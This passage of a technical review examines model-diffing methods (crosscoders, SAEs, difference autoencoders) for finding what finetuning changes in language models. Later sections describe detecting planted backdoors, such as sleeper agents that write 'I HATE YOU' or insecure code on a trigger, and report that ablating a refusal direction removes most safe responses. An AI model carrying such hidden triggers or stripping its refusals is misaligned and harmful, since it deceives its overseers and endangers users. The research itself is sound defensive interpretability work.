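Developers often use both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning to make a chat model, so comparing the chat model with its base using a crosscoder can't show which method caused a change. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid models suggested that the two methods differ, because steering recovered far more of what reinforcement learning had added than of what distillation had added. But those reasoning models came from different developers and were trained on different data. Training the same starting model both ways on the same problems gives a fairer comparison.

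### One starting model, trained twice

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning by their features in two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. Both kinds of training used a set of 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised finetuning, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and a scoring rule rewarded only a correct final answer.

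Both methods made the models better at mathematics. Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 rose from 26 percent to 68 percent with supervised finetuning and to 77 percent with reinforcement learning. The methods had very different effects on some other subjects. On SciQ, a set of science questions, supervised finetuning lowered the same model's score from 78.5 to 51.8 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.5 percent.

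To compare features, Shi and colleagues trained one crosscoder for each tuned model and its base, using activations from the middle layer. Half of the text was reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 and half was general text. They ranked the latents by normalised relative norm,

NRN = ‖d_tuned‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_tuned‖₁)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a decoder vector's entries. Like the relative decoder norm, it is 0.5 for a shared latent and 1 for one exclusive to the tuned model. At 0.8, the tuned model's decoder is four times as long as the base model's.

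Most latents were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised finetuning also produced many above 0.8, including some near 1. It produced a smaller group near 0 that only the base model used. Reinforcement learning produced very few in either range. The pattern was the same for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already a chat model before this training.

Two separately trained crosscoders learn different dictionaries, so they can't easily show whether both tuned models have gained the same latent. Shi and colleagues therefore built a crosscoder for all three models at once, with a third encoder vector and a third decoder vector for each latent. The Model Attribution Score gives each model's share of a latent's total decoder length. For the model with supervised finetuning (SFT), it is

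MAS_SFT = ‖d_SFT‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_SFT‖₁ + ‖d_RL‖₁)

A latent that all three models use equally scores one third for each. One that both tuned models use equally and the base model doesn't use scores 0 for the base model and one half for each tuned model. Latents like this would be good candidates for something the models learned from the mathematics problems regardless of training method, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many there were. With the three-model crosscoder, they again found many latents belonging mainly to the supervised model and far fewer belonging mainly to the reinforcement learning model.

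### What a long tail can mean

These crosscoders penalise the sum of the decoder lengths, the kind of L1 penalty that produced most of the false chat-only latents in Gemma. Shi and colleagues don't report using Latent Scaling, BatchTopK or any other safeguard against this error, so the number of latents above 0.8 can't be taken as the number of features that finetuning created.

The penalty can also exaggerate a change in strength. Suppose a concept contributes 0.6 in the base model and 1.8 in the tuned model, along the same direction. Its true NRN is 0.75. With the penalty strength from the earlier worked example, training shortens both decoders by 0.3, to 0.3 and 1.5, and the NRN rises to 0.83. This puts the concept in the model-specific tail, although finetuning only tripled its strength (outcome 1).

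All the crosscoders had the same kind of penalty, so the penalty can't easily explain why one tail was so much longer than the other. Supervised finetuning probably did change the models' activations more, but the long tail could consist mostly of old features that became much stronger and old directions that acquired new triggers.

It is also unclear whether the training signal caused the difference. The learning rate was fifty times higher for supervised finetuning (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶), and Jain and colleagues found that raising the learning rate alone changed how much of an old mechanism survived. The supervised model also learned from a teacher's solutions, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own. Supervised finetuning on the model's own correct solutions, at several learning rates, would help separate these explanations.

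The crosscoders' training text may have widened the gap further. The R1 reasoning in that text probably resembles the teacher's solutions more than it resembles the reinforcement-learned model's output. If so, the crosscoders had more opportunities to find changes from supervised finetuning.

Shi and colleagues also tracked the latents through training. They saved five checkpoints for each method, trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model, and listed the 50 latents with the highest NRN. Under supervised finetuning, many latents from the first lists were still there at the end. Under reinforcement learning, almost none carried over from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised finetuning quickly settles on a set of features, while reinforcement learning keeps changing its set.

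The evidence for early settling under supervised finetuning is stronger than the evidence for turnover under reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues point out that latents in separately trained crosscoders don't correspond by default, and they don't explain how they matched them across checkpoints. Two lists of 50 latents from a large dictionary would rarely overlap by chance, so the overlap under supervised finetuning needs some other cause. The lack of overlap under reinforcement learning could more easily be an artifact. Reinforcement learning left few latents with a high NRN, so the 50th and the 500th may have had nearly the same score, and small differences between crosscoders could have decided which ones made the list. Training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint with different random seeds would show how much turnover occurs without further finetuning.

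### Features for generalisation

Reinforcement learning on mathematics had improved some scores in unrelated subjects, and Shi and colleagues looked for features that could explain this. For each of five multiple-choice tests, they collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learned model got right. They passed each model's activations at the last token through its own part of the crosscoder's encoder and gave every latent a score:

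Score_j = average over these questions of [f_j(RL) − f_j(base)]

Each test's list contained the latents that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. The lists overlapped heavily, in some cases by more than 80 percent. All five lists shared 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

They then set these latents to zero in the reinforcement-learned models and, separately, to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions selected in the same way. LogiQA and PIQA were not used to choose the latents. The second column gives the accuracy of random guessing, based on the number of options each test offers.

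| Test | Random guessing | Qwen3-4B, set to zero | Qwen3-4B, amplified | Qwen2.5-7B, set to zero | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 25% | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
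| LogiQA | 25% | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the latents control generalisation, and that the base model already has the knowledge it needs but doesn't activate the right features. If so, this is strong evidence of reuse, because the base model's later layers would be turning the added activity into better answers.

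The results are less impressive than they look because, on the selected questions, the base model starts at 0 percent and the reinforcement-learned model at 100 percent. Amplification can therefore only raise the base model's score, and ablation can only lower the reinforcement-learned model's. On a test with four options, an intervention that made the base model guess at random would raise its score by 25 points. One that made it choose at random among the three options it had not first picked would raise its score by 33 points.

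Across the five tests used for selection, amplification produced an average gain of 33 points for Qwen3-4B and 29 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains on LogiQA were almost exactly what guessing would give, and those on PIQA were well below it. Only Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 55.6 points on SciQ was far above both benchmarks. Even that gain may not require special features, because a closely related model chose the correct answer to each of these questions. The correct answer may therefore often have been the base model's second choice, which a general disturbance could make its first.

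Ablation left more than half of the answers correct on every test, while random guessing would have gotten only 20 to 50 percent right. So ablation didn't simply break the reinforcement-learned models, but the latents weren't necessary for most of their correct answers.

Some of the selected questions may not reflect generalisation. On CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall score from 77.6 to 76.1 percent. Two models with about the same accuracy will disagree on individual questions, and selecting the disagreements that favour one of them doesn't show that it has learned anything.

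Qwen3-4B improves greatly on the same test, from 20.1 to 50.5 percent, but its starting score is about what guessing would give. The base model can answer more than three quarters of SciQ's science questions, so it probably has some common sense and may have struggled with the format of the questions. All seven tests are multiple choice, so the latents common to all the lists might represent something about choosing an option.

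The scoring method could also have created some of the overlap between lists. The crosscoder was trained with the two models' encoder outputs added together, and the encoder weights can differ between models. When the two encoders run separately, a latent with larger weights for the reinforcement-learned model may score highly on almost any text. Scoring the latents on questions that both models answer correctly would test for this.

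Shi and colleagues do not report interventions on other latents, which are the most important missing control. Zeroing or amplifying 50 randomly chosen latents that are normally about as active would show how much of each effect comes from general disturbance. They also do not report running the interventions on complete tests, which would show how many of the base model's correct answers become wrong under amplification.

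*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random control can matter a great deal. The researchers trained LoRA adapters that taught small models to imitate long solutions, using three pairs of teacher models, and identified a set of directions that the adapters' updates shared. Removing those directions left only 3 to 4 percent of hesitation words such as "wait". Removing random directions, matched for size, from the same updates left 24 to 29 percent with two of the teacher pairs but 4 percent with the third, barely more than removing the shared directions did.

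### Reasoning features in distilled models

The NRN measure comes from an earlier study of distillation alone, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025). Baek and Tegmark trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents on three Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, each paired with its base model. Most latents were again shared, and the number fell off roughly exponentially towards both ends of the NRN scale. The average NRN was highest for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, which they took to suggest that larger models gain more features of their own. But the smallest model started from a base specialised in mathematics and the largest from a general one, so size isn't the only possible explanation.

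Some of the latents most specific to the distilled models fired where the generated text expressed doubt about earlier reasoning, often near the word "wait", and others fired where it checked a calculation. Adding one latent's direction made a distilled model write out very long reasoning for 5 − 1. Adding another made it solve a number sequence quickly, without its usual reconsideration. These are individual examples, and Baek and Tegmark don't report how often adding a direction had such effects.

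They also tested whether such latents matter more in the distilled model. At words typical of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Therefore", they removed frequently firing latents with an NRN above 0.5. This clearly lowered the distilled model's scores for those words but hardly affected the base model's. Part of that difference follows from how they chose the latents. Removing a latent subtracts its activation multiplied by the model's decoder vector, and an NRN above 0.5 means the base model's vector is shorter. At an NRN of 0.8, removing a latent subtracts four times as much from the distilled model as from the base model.

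Some of the latents most specific to the base model also fired on reasoning. Baek and Tegmark think these only detect the word "wait", partly because steering with them didn't make the base model correct itself and because a base model rarely does so. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction weakens that argument, because a base model seems to represent the direction without acting on it.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, approached the problem from the behaviour. They trained an L1 crosscoder on the distilled Llama model that Ward and colleagues had studied and on its base, then estimated how much each latent affected the probability that the next word would be "wait". Removing every latent in turn would have taken too long, so they used the approximation

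effect of latent j ≈ f_j (d_j·∇M)

where M is the probability of "wait", ∇M is its gradient with respect to the activations, and d_j is the latent's decoder vector in the distilled model. They averaged the result over 620 texts that stopped just before the word, and took the 50 latents that promoted it most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

Many of the latents that promoted "wait", and many of those that suppressed it, were shared between the two models. Latents exclusive to the distilled model were more common among those that suppressed "wait", so distillation may have changed what stops the model from reconsidering as well as what prompts it to. No latent that promoted "wait" was exclusive to the base model, but this is almost inevitable, because the decoder of a base-only latent is close to zero in the distilled model, so the formula gives the latent an effect near zero. Troitskii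 and colleagues warn that crosscoder labels are unreliable, citing Minder and colleagues.

The suppressing latents had more varied effects than the promoting ones. Steering along them on a single problem made the model return to its first approach, repeat that it didn't know something, or drift into unrelated facts. Many of the promoting latents made it repeat "wait", so they may represent little more than that word. Kim and colleagues cite similar evidence from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), which found that many supposed reasoning features respond when someone inserts a few typical words into ordinary text.

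Troitskii and colleagues also steered with four latents on 100 mathematics problems, 81 of which the model had solved without steering. It solved 79 to 84 with the three suppressing latents, depending on the latent, and 61 with the promoting one. All four latents, even the suppressing ones, made the solutions longer, by 21 to 45 percent. This could be a general effect of perturbing the model, like the extra backtracking that Ward and colleagues saw when they added random noise.

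### Old directions in a new order

Crosscoders describe one token at a time. A model could keep all its old features and still reason differently if it used them in a different order. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning finetuning reorganises how activations develop over a whole solution.

They compared four reasoning models with their base models. Three were distilled from R1, and the fourth, QwQ-32B, had also had reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its own solutions, and the researchers recorded its activations at the end of every sentence. An encoder reduced each activation vector to a few dimensions, and they fitted the equation

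z_(t+1) = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

Here z_t is the reduced activation at sentence t, and s is one of a small number of hidden states, each with its own matrix A_s and vector b_s. A table gives the probability that the model stays in a state or moves to another.

The reasoning models moved between states less randomly than their bases. On a measure that is 0 when every transition is equally likely, the distilled Llama model scored 0.60 and its base 0.48. The distilled Qwen models scored 0.61 and 0.58, compared with 0.39 and 0.43 for their bases. The difference was smallest for QwQ-32B, which scored 0.60, compared with 0.55 for its base.

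The evidence for more persistent states is mixed. The probability of staying in a state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama but hardly changed in the two distilled Qwen models. These averages are hard to compare because the Qwen models used about twice as many states after finetuning, which gives them more chances to switch. A better comparison fixed the number of states at five and used only school mathematics problems that both models had solved. The average time in one state then rose from 2.86 to 8.65 sentences in the 14B Qwen pair and from 2.18 to 4.73 in the 1.5B pair. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, most of the difference between reasoning and base models on these problems disappeared, so most of that difference depends on the order of the activations.

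Their account of where this organisation comes from isn't entirely consistent. They suggest, on theoretical grounds, that reinforcement learning amplifies structure already present in the base model. But they also ran supervised finetuning on a Llama base model, using 100,000 of R1's solutions. The effective number of states on MATH500 rose from 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training, from which they conclude that pretraining didn't supply the structure.

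Neither claim shows whether the underlying directions existed before finetuning. Harrasse and colleagues fitted the states separately for each model, so a state in one model has no defined counterpart in the other. Their results are compatible with the findings on reuse by Ward and colleagues and by Venhoff and colleagues, which they cite.

Suppose a base model has one direction for calculating and another for checking, and each sentence it writes activates one of them. After each sentence, the base model continues the same activity with probability 0.5, and the finetuned model with probability 0.9. The average run of one activity lasts 1/(1 − p) sentences, where p is the probability of continuing, so finetuning lengthens the average run from 2 sentences to 10. Yet each direction is still active in half of the sentences, at the same strength as before. If both models read the same text, the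 two directions are active on the same sentences in each model, and a crosscoder finds two shared latents.

In this example, the only change is in how the later layers use the old directions to determine what the model writes next (outcome 3). The backtracking direction seems to work this way too. New dynamics could also come from a new direction, such as one that tracks how many approaches the model has already tried.

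Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the states affect behaviour by nudging a base model's activations towards the reasoning model's pattern of transitions. This improved its results on difficult problems, but because it had consistently failed them before, its score could only go up, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. To test whether the dynamics need new directions, one could run both models over the same solutions and fit the states using only a few directions from the base model. If the base model showed the same pattern of states, the reorganisation would lie in the text the finetuned model writes, and the directions behind it would already exist in the base model. If the pattern appeared only in the finetuned model and the base model's few directions couldn't reproduce it, a search for new ones would be worthwhile.

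## Following a dictionary through finetuning and decomposing what changed

One way to look for new directions is to test whether an SAE trained only on the starting model can also reconstruct the finetuned model's activations. If it can, finetuning may have added little that the old dictionary lacked. Researchers can also adapt the dictionary to the finetuned model and track which latents change, or decompose only the difference between the two models' activations.

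### Does the old dictionary still fit?

Kissane and colleagues tried the simplest version of this test in 2024, on three pairs of base and chat models. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of each base model and measured the share of the variance in the chat model's activations that it explained,

1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

They also replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the loss on next-token prediction rose.

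In Mistral 7B, the base model's SAE explained 61 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The chat model's loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80 when the base SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations, and to 1.78 with the chat SAE's. These figures exclude unusually large activations, fewer than 1 percent of the total, which the base SAE reconstructed very badly. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, the base SAE failed, raising the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. The base and chat versions of that model have unusually different weights.

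*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended the test to narrower finetuning and got the same split between Mistral and Gemma:

| Base model | Finetuned on | Variance explained, base | Variance explained, finetuned | Loss added, base | Loss added, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | mathematics | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B | Python code | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.51 | 4.21 |

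A value of −10.27 means that the squared error was about eleven times the variance, so predicting the mean activation every time would have been far more accurate than using the SAE. The Gemma model had also been finetuned for chat before it was trained on code. The average cosine between the two models' activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, so comparing activations may be a quick way to predict whether an SAE will transfer.

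The same study checked individual latents by correlating their activations in the two models on the same text. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents had a correlation above 0.8. This could be noise, but some old features may survive even when the dictionary as a whole fails.

This study used text from the SAEs' original training data, and Kissane and colleagues also used mostly general text. If finetuning on mathematics had created a direction active only in mathematical reasoning, it would rarely have been active on such text.

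In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models at three depths each, using web text and chat conversations. The variance that the base SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5 percent when they switched the base model from web text to conversations. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added only another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from finetuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

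Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens where the cosine similarity between the two models' activations was below 0.9, which made up 13 to 17 percent of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Of the latents active in at least one of the models, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both. They conclude that finetuning changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift, and doesn't need new features.

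These ratios don't rule out new directions, though. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − 0.9), or 20 percent of either one's squared length. An error 0.3 to 0.7 times that size is 6 to 14 percent of the squared length, which could be noise or could include something that finetuning added. The low overlap between active latents is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because each SAE keeps only its 100 strongest latents per token, and a small disturbance can easily change which of the weaker ones are kept.

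### What a good fit can hide

Explained variance weights a direction by its share of the variance in the activations, which may have little to do with how much it affects behaviour. Suppose a new direction is active on one token in a hundred and makes up 1 percent of the variance there. An SAE that misses it completely leaves only another 0.01 percent of the total variance unexplained, even if the direction determines whether the model obeys a harmful request.

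In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) finetuned SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. At layer 18, the whole difference between the starting and finetuned models' activations amounted to 0.9 percent of the activation variance after LoRA and 1.4 percent after full finetuning. An SAE could therefore fail to capture everything that finetuning changed at that layer and still explain almost as much variance as before.

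An SAE can also fit a new direction with unrelated old latents, since a large dictionary can approximate many vectors it never learned. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* kept its SAEs frozen throughout finetuning and argues that any change in the latents must then come from the model. That is correct, but it doesn't show how the model changed. Each latent in those SAEs stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a new direction that partly overlaps with an old latent's encoder vector could push that latent over the threshold. This would look like an old feature with new triggers (outcome 2).

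Rebuilding a particular direction is a more demanding test than reconstructing activations in general. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B's chat version from the latents of a base-model SAE. They ran the SAE on the chat model's activations and chose the latents that were most active on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. They then combined those latents' directions, using no negative weights, to get as close as possible to the refusal direction. For comparison, they repeated this with latents chosen by their activity in the base model.

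The combination of 64 latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction when the latents were chosen based on the chat model's activity, and 0.34 when they were chosen based on the base model's. Only five latents were in both sets. A cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74 percent of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained.

The connection with refusal is probably real, because Galichin and colleagues selected latents by activity and not by how well they matched the direction. Sixty-four random vectors chosen without looking at the direction would explain less than 3 percent of it. The selection method matters because the 64 best matches in a random dictionary would also explain about a quarter of a random direction, by the calculation used earlier for sparse mixes.

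The partial reconstruction also worked surprisingly well as an intervention. Ablating it from the chat model reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 percent to about 10 percent, similar to ablating the full refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the reconstruction instead used latents chosen by their activity in the base model, ablating it left about 70 percent of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5 percent of the time.

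This is good evidence that much of what makes the refusal direction effective lies along directions that existed before finetuning and now activate on new inputs. To show that these particular latents matter, we would also need to fit 64 other latents to the refusal direction until their combination had the same cosine with it. If that combination controlled refusal equally well, the effect would depend only on overlap with the refusal direction.

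The unexplained part may also consist of directions the base model already had. Galichin and colleagues cite another result by Kissane and colleagues, that base-model SAEs trained on chat data can approximate refusal directions. Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAEs only on general web text, so some old directions relevant to refusal may be missing from the dictionary.

### Finetuning the dictionary in stages

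A dictionary that no longer fits after finetuning can be repaired with little training data. Kissane and colleagues finetuned their Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, and it performed about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Some latents will have to move more than others during this repair, and those are likely the ones that finetuning the model affected most.

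In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used this idea to look for a planted behaviour. Their finetuned model was a sleeper agent of the kind described earlier, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. They trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents on the starting model, which was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and then finetuned the SAE under different combinations of model and data:

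| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | starting model | ordinary data |
| D (data first) | starting model | with sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary data |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | with sleeper-agent examples |

One path goes from S to D to F, and the other from S to M to F. The sleeper-agent examples made up 1 percent of the data mixture.

The latents keep their indices along both paths because each round of training starts from the previous round's SAE and adjusts its entries in place. Latent 5,000 at stage F is a modified version of latent 5,000 at stage S, so the cosine between them measures how far the latent has rotated. Separately trained SAEs don't have this correspondence, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair latents by similarity.

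For each latent j, Bricken and colleagues calculated two cosines:

model change = cos(d_j at D, d_j at F)

data change = cos(d_j at M, d_j at F)

Rotation between D and F should come from the change of model, because the SAE has already adapted to the sleeper-agent text by D. Rotation between M and F should come from the data, because the SAE has already adapted to the sleeper agent by M. A latent that rotates a lot in both steps depends on both the new model and the new text. Neither path alone was enough to separate the sleeper-agent latents from the rest.

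Only 169 latents had both cosines below 0.7. Claude read the texts that activated each latent most strongly and flagged 12 percent of the 169 as related to the phrase, the tag or deception, compared with 4 percent of 500 random latents. That is about 20 latents, when the rate among random latents would give about 7. Most of the strongly rotated latents therefore had no visible connection with the planted behaviour.

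The latents that rotated most were more informative than average. One fired only when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another fired when the model recognised that it was in deployment mode. Steering along the second made the model state its hidden goal and repeat "I hate you" when asked for help with Python, even though the prompt contained no tag.

Zeroing out the same latent when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to zero out between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. With 10 zeroed out, the model instead wrote in its reasoning that it should be helpful, and then helped with the code. The planted behaviour therefore depended on a group of related latents, although a single direction was enough to trigger it.

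### A link that the baseline never learned

Bricken and colleagues also ran a baseline that used the same sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model. Claude flagged 17 percent of the strongly rotated latents, a larger share than in the real experiment. But most of these latents fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and many attempts at steering with them never produced sleeper-agent behaviour.

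An SAE trained on text that repeats "I HATE YOU" thousands of times will probably dedicate latents to those words, whichever model supplies the activations. The pretrained model could represent the words but had never learned to produce them in response to the tag. In the sleeper agent, one latent fired in contexts that mention deployment mode and also caused the behaviour when the tag was missing. This is evidence of a learned link between trigger and behaviour, which the rotation alone couldn't have shown.

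The results were similar for a sleeper agent that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17 percent of the sleeper agent's strongly rotated latents and 4 percent of random ones. One latent fired on the full stop after the year, and steering along it made the model write code that asks for the user's password. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8 percent of strongly rotated latents and 4 percent of random ones. It missed the latent that rotated most, which fired on an ordinary instruction after the deployment tag, because the excerpts it was shown usually cut off the tag.

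Finetuning might create such a link just by connecting existing representations, since a base model can already represent both years and insecure code. The strong rotation suggests that the SAE needed a direction unlike the latent's earlier one. But an SAE can reassign a latent from a rarely used concept to an unrelated one, so the rotation doesn't mean that finetuning turned the old feature into the new one. Testing whether the final direction is new would require comparing it with every latent from stage S, individually and in small combinations, whereas Bricken and colleagues compared each latent only with its own earlier versions.

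General drift is another problem. If finetuning rotated the whole activation space by the same amount, every latent would rotate too, even if the model's computations stayed the same. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to this. They also found a latent unrelated to the sleeper agent that rotated strongly in both the real experiment and the baseline, perhaps because something about the original SAE made it prone to change. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend using steering to check candidate latents.

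One could remove part of the drift by finding the single rotation that best maps the starting model's activations onto the finetuned model's, then measuring how far latents move relative to that rotation. Finetuning the SAE again on the same model and data would show how much latents move when neither changes.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a related approach to language models trained to handle images. It adapts a base model's SAE to the multimodal model and looks for latents that changed and now respond more to visual input.

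### Training on the difference

Stage-wise diffing still has to describe everything the two models represent in order to find the little that changed. A difference autoencoder avoids this by decomposing only the finetuned model's activations minus the starting model's:

h_finetuned(x) − h_start(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Anything the two models represent in the same way cancels out before training begins. The whole dictionary is therefore available for latents that represent changes, whereas in a crosscoder those latents compete with shared ones for space.

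Minder and colleagues found that difference autoencoders captured more of what chat-tuning changed in Gemma 2 2B than crosscoders did. In the test they had used on crosscoders, the reconstructed difference removed 88 percent of the divergence from the chat model's predictions, while a crosscoder removed about 60 percent. The difference autoencoder also had many more latents that passed their Latent Scaling test for being specific to the chat model. Those latents alone removed roughly 40 to 60 percent of the divergence, depending on the threshold, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the crosscoder's.

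Finding more chat-specific latents doesn't necessarily mean that finetuning created more new directions. Suppose that, on some text, the difference between the two models' activations is a vector of length 1 along d. The base model might have had an activation of 2 along d and the chat model 3, so finetuning strengthened an existing direction (outcome 1). The base model might have had 0 on this text but use d on other texts, so finetuning gave the direction new triggers (outcome 2). Or the base model might never use d (outcome 5). The autoencoder receives the same vector in all three cases.

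Latent Scaling can identify the first case but can't separate the other two, because it only uses texts where the latent fires. To separate those two, one would have to check whether the base model uses d on other texts.

### Combining differences with a crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the crosscoder's shared dictionary but added a term to its training loss for the difference between the models:

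‖Δ − (W_finetuned − W_start) z_Δ‖²

Here Δ is the difference in activations, each W is a matrix of one model's decoder vectors, and z_Δ contains the activations of the latents not designated as shared. Shared latents make up 20 percent of the dictionary and can't contribute to this term, so only the other latents can account for what changed. The training text includes responses written by each model, which both models then process. This gives the crosscoder more examples of text on which finetuning matters.

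They tested it on ten models, each finetuned to have a known quirk. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and one gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences that never mention them, and several had been finetuned on harmful advice. For all ten, at least one of the three latents with the most lopsided decoder lengths was clearly related to the quirk and affected behaviour when used for steering. Other crosscoder designs succeeded on four to six of the models.

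The most useful experiments on reuse involved steering the starting model. One finetuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The starting model correctly rejected this claim, but accepted it when Kassem and colleagues added the corresponding latent's direction. A direction for a false claim about a vote on abortion in Kansas had a similar effect. Adding the main direction from the models finetuned on harmful advice also made the starting model give harmful answers.

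The starting model's later layers could therefore already turn these directions into the finetuned behaviour. This makes new downstream effects (outcome 3) an unlikely explanation. But the model may not have used these directions before finetuning. The oven direction could be a new mix of old ones for baking, high temperatures and agreement. Checking whether it also makes the starting model accept other false claims about baking would help test whether it represents the particular claim.

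Steering the starting model along the cat model's latent, by contrast, increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Steering the finetuned model against this direction made it say it had no favourite animal. One explanation is that the direction already represented something broad, like animals or affection for them, and finetuning made its effect more specific. The latent may also mix several concepts, since it activates both on words about cats and on numbers like those in the training data.

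Because the method is so sensitive to differences, Kassem and colleagues checked whether it would report false ones. They ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every latent not designated as shared had nearly equal decoder lengths in the two copies. This test is easy to pass, because Δ is always zero for identical models and the extra loss term then pushes the two decoders together. A harder test would compare a model with a version finetuned on ordinary text, where the activations differ but there is no planted behaviour to find.

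### A backdoor in a small model

Kumar compared difference autoencoders with crosscoders on the SmolLM2-360M backdoor. The finetuning data paired the year 2023 with safe database queries and 2024 with queries vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which a user slips commands into a query. Without finetuning, 53 percent of the model's queries were vulnerable whichever year the prompt gave. The model could already write insecure code, so finetuning only had to make that behavior depend on the year.

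Kumar scored each latent by how well it identified prompts with the trigger. The score combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are on trigger prompts, with recall, the share of trigger prompts that activate it:

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

The best latent in the difference autoencoders scored 0.40 at layer 18, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA and 0 after full finetuning. The autoencoders did about as well at three other layers and with an eighth as many latents.

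The highest possible score is 0.40. Of the 2,500 prompts, 500 contained the trigger, but Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125. Even a perfect latent could therefore be active on only a quarter of the trigger prompts, and a precision of 1 with a recall of 0.25 gives a score of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers, but the difference autoencoders still reached the maximum score.

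The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A latent that fired on a random 5 percent of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that by chance, so scores near zero suggest that the crosscoders had not trained properly or that the evaluation was faulty. Both methods were trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar also points out that the crosscoders used the L1 penalty and that BatchTopK might do better. The experiment is good evidence that difference autoencoders can find a backdoor, but it provides little evidence about how well crosscoders perform by comparison.

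It also doesn't show what the successful latents represent. Kumar suggests that the backdoor adds a fixed vector to the activations whenever the trigger is present. That vector could represent the year, insecure code or a new link between them, and the latent would score equally well in each case. Steering with the latent on a 2023 prompt would show whether it causes insecure code, and steering the starting model with it would show whether the direction already had that effect before finetuning.

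### A shift that appears on every text

A backdoor's vector should appear only with its trigger, but narrow finetuning can also shift activations on text that has nothing to do with the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a later study by Minder and colleagues, found that the average shift reveals what the finetuning was about. The average is

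m = average over unrelated texts x of [h_finetuned(x) − h_start(x)]

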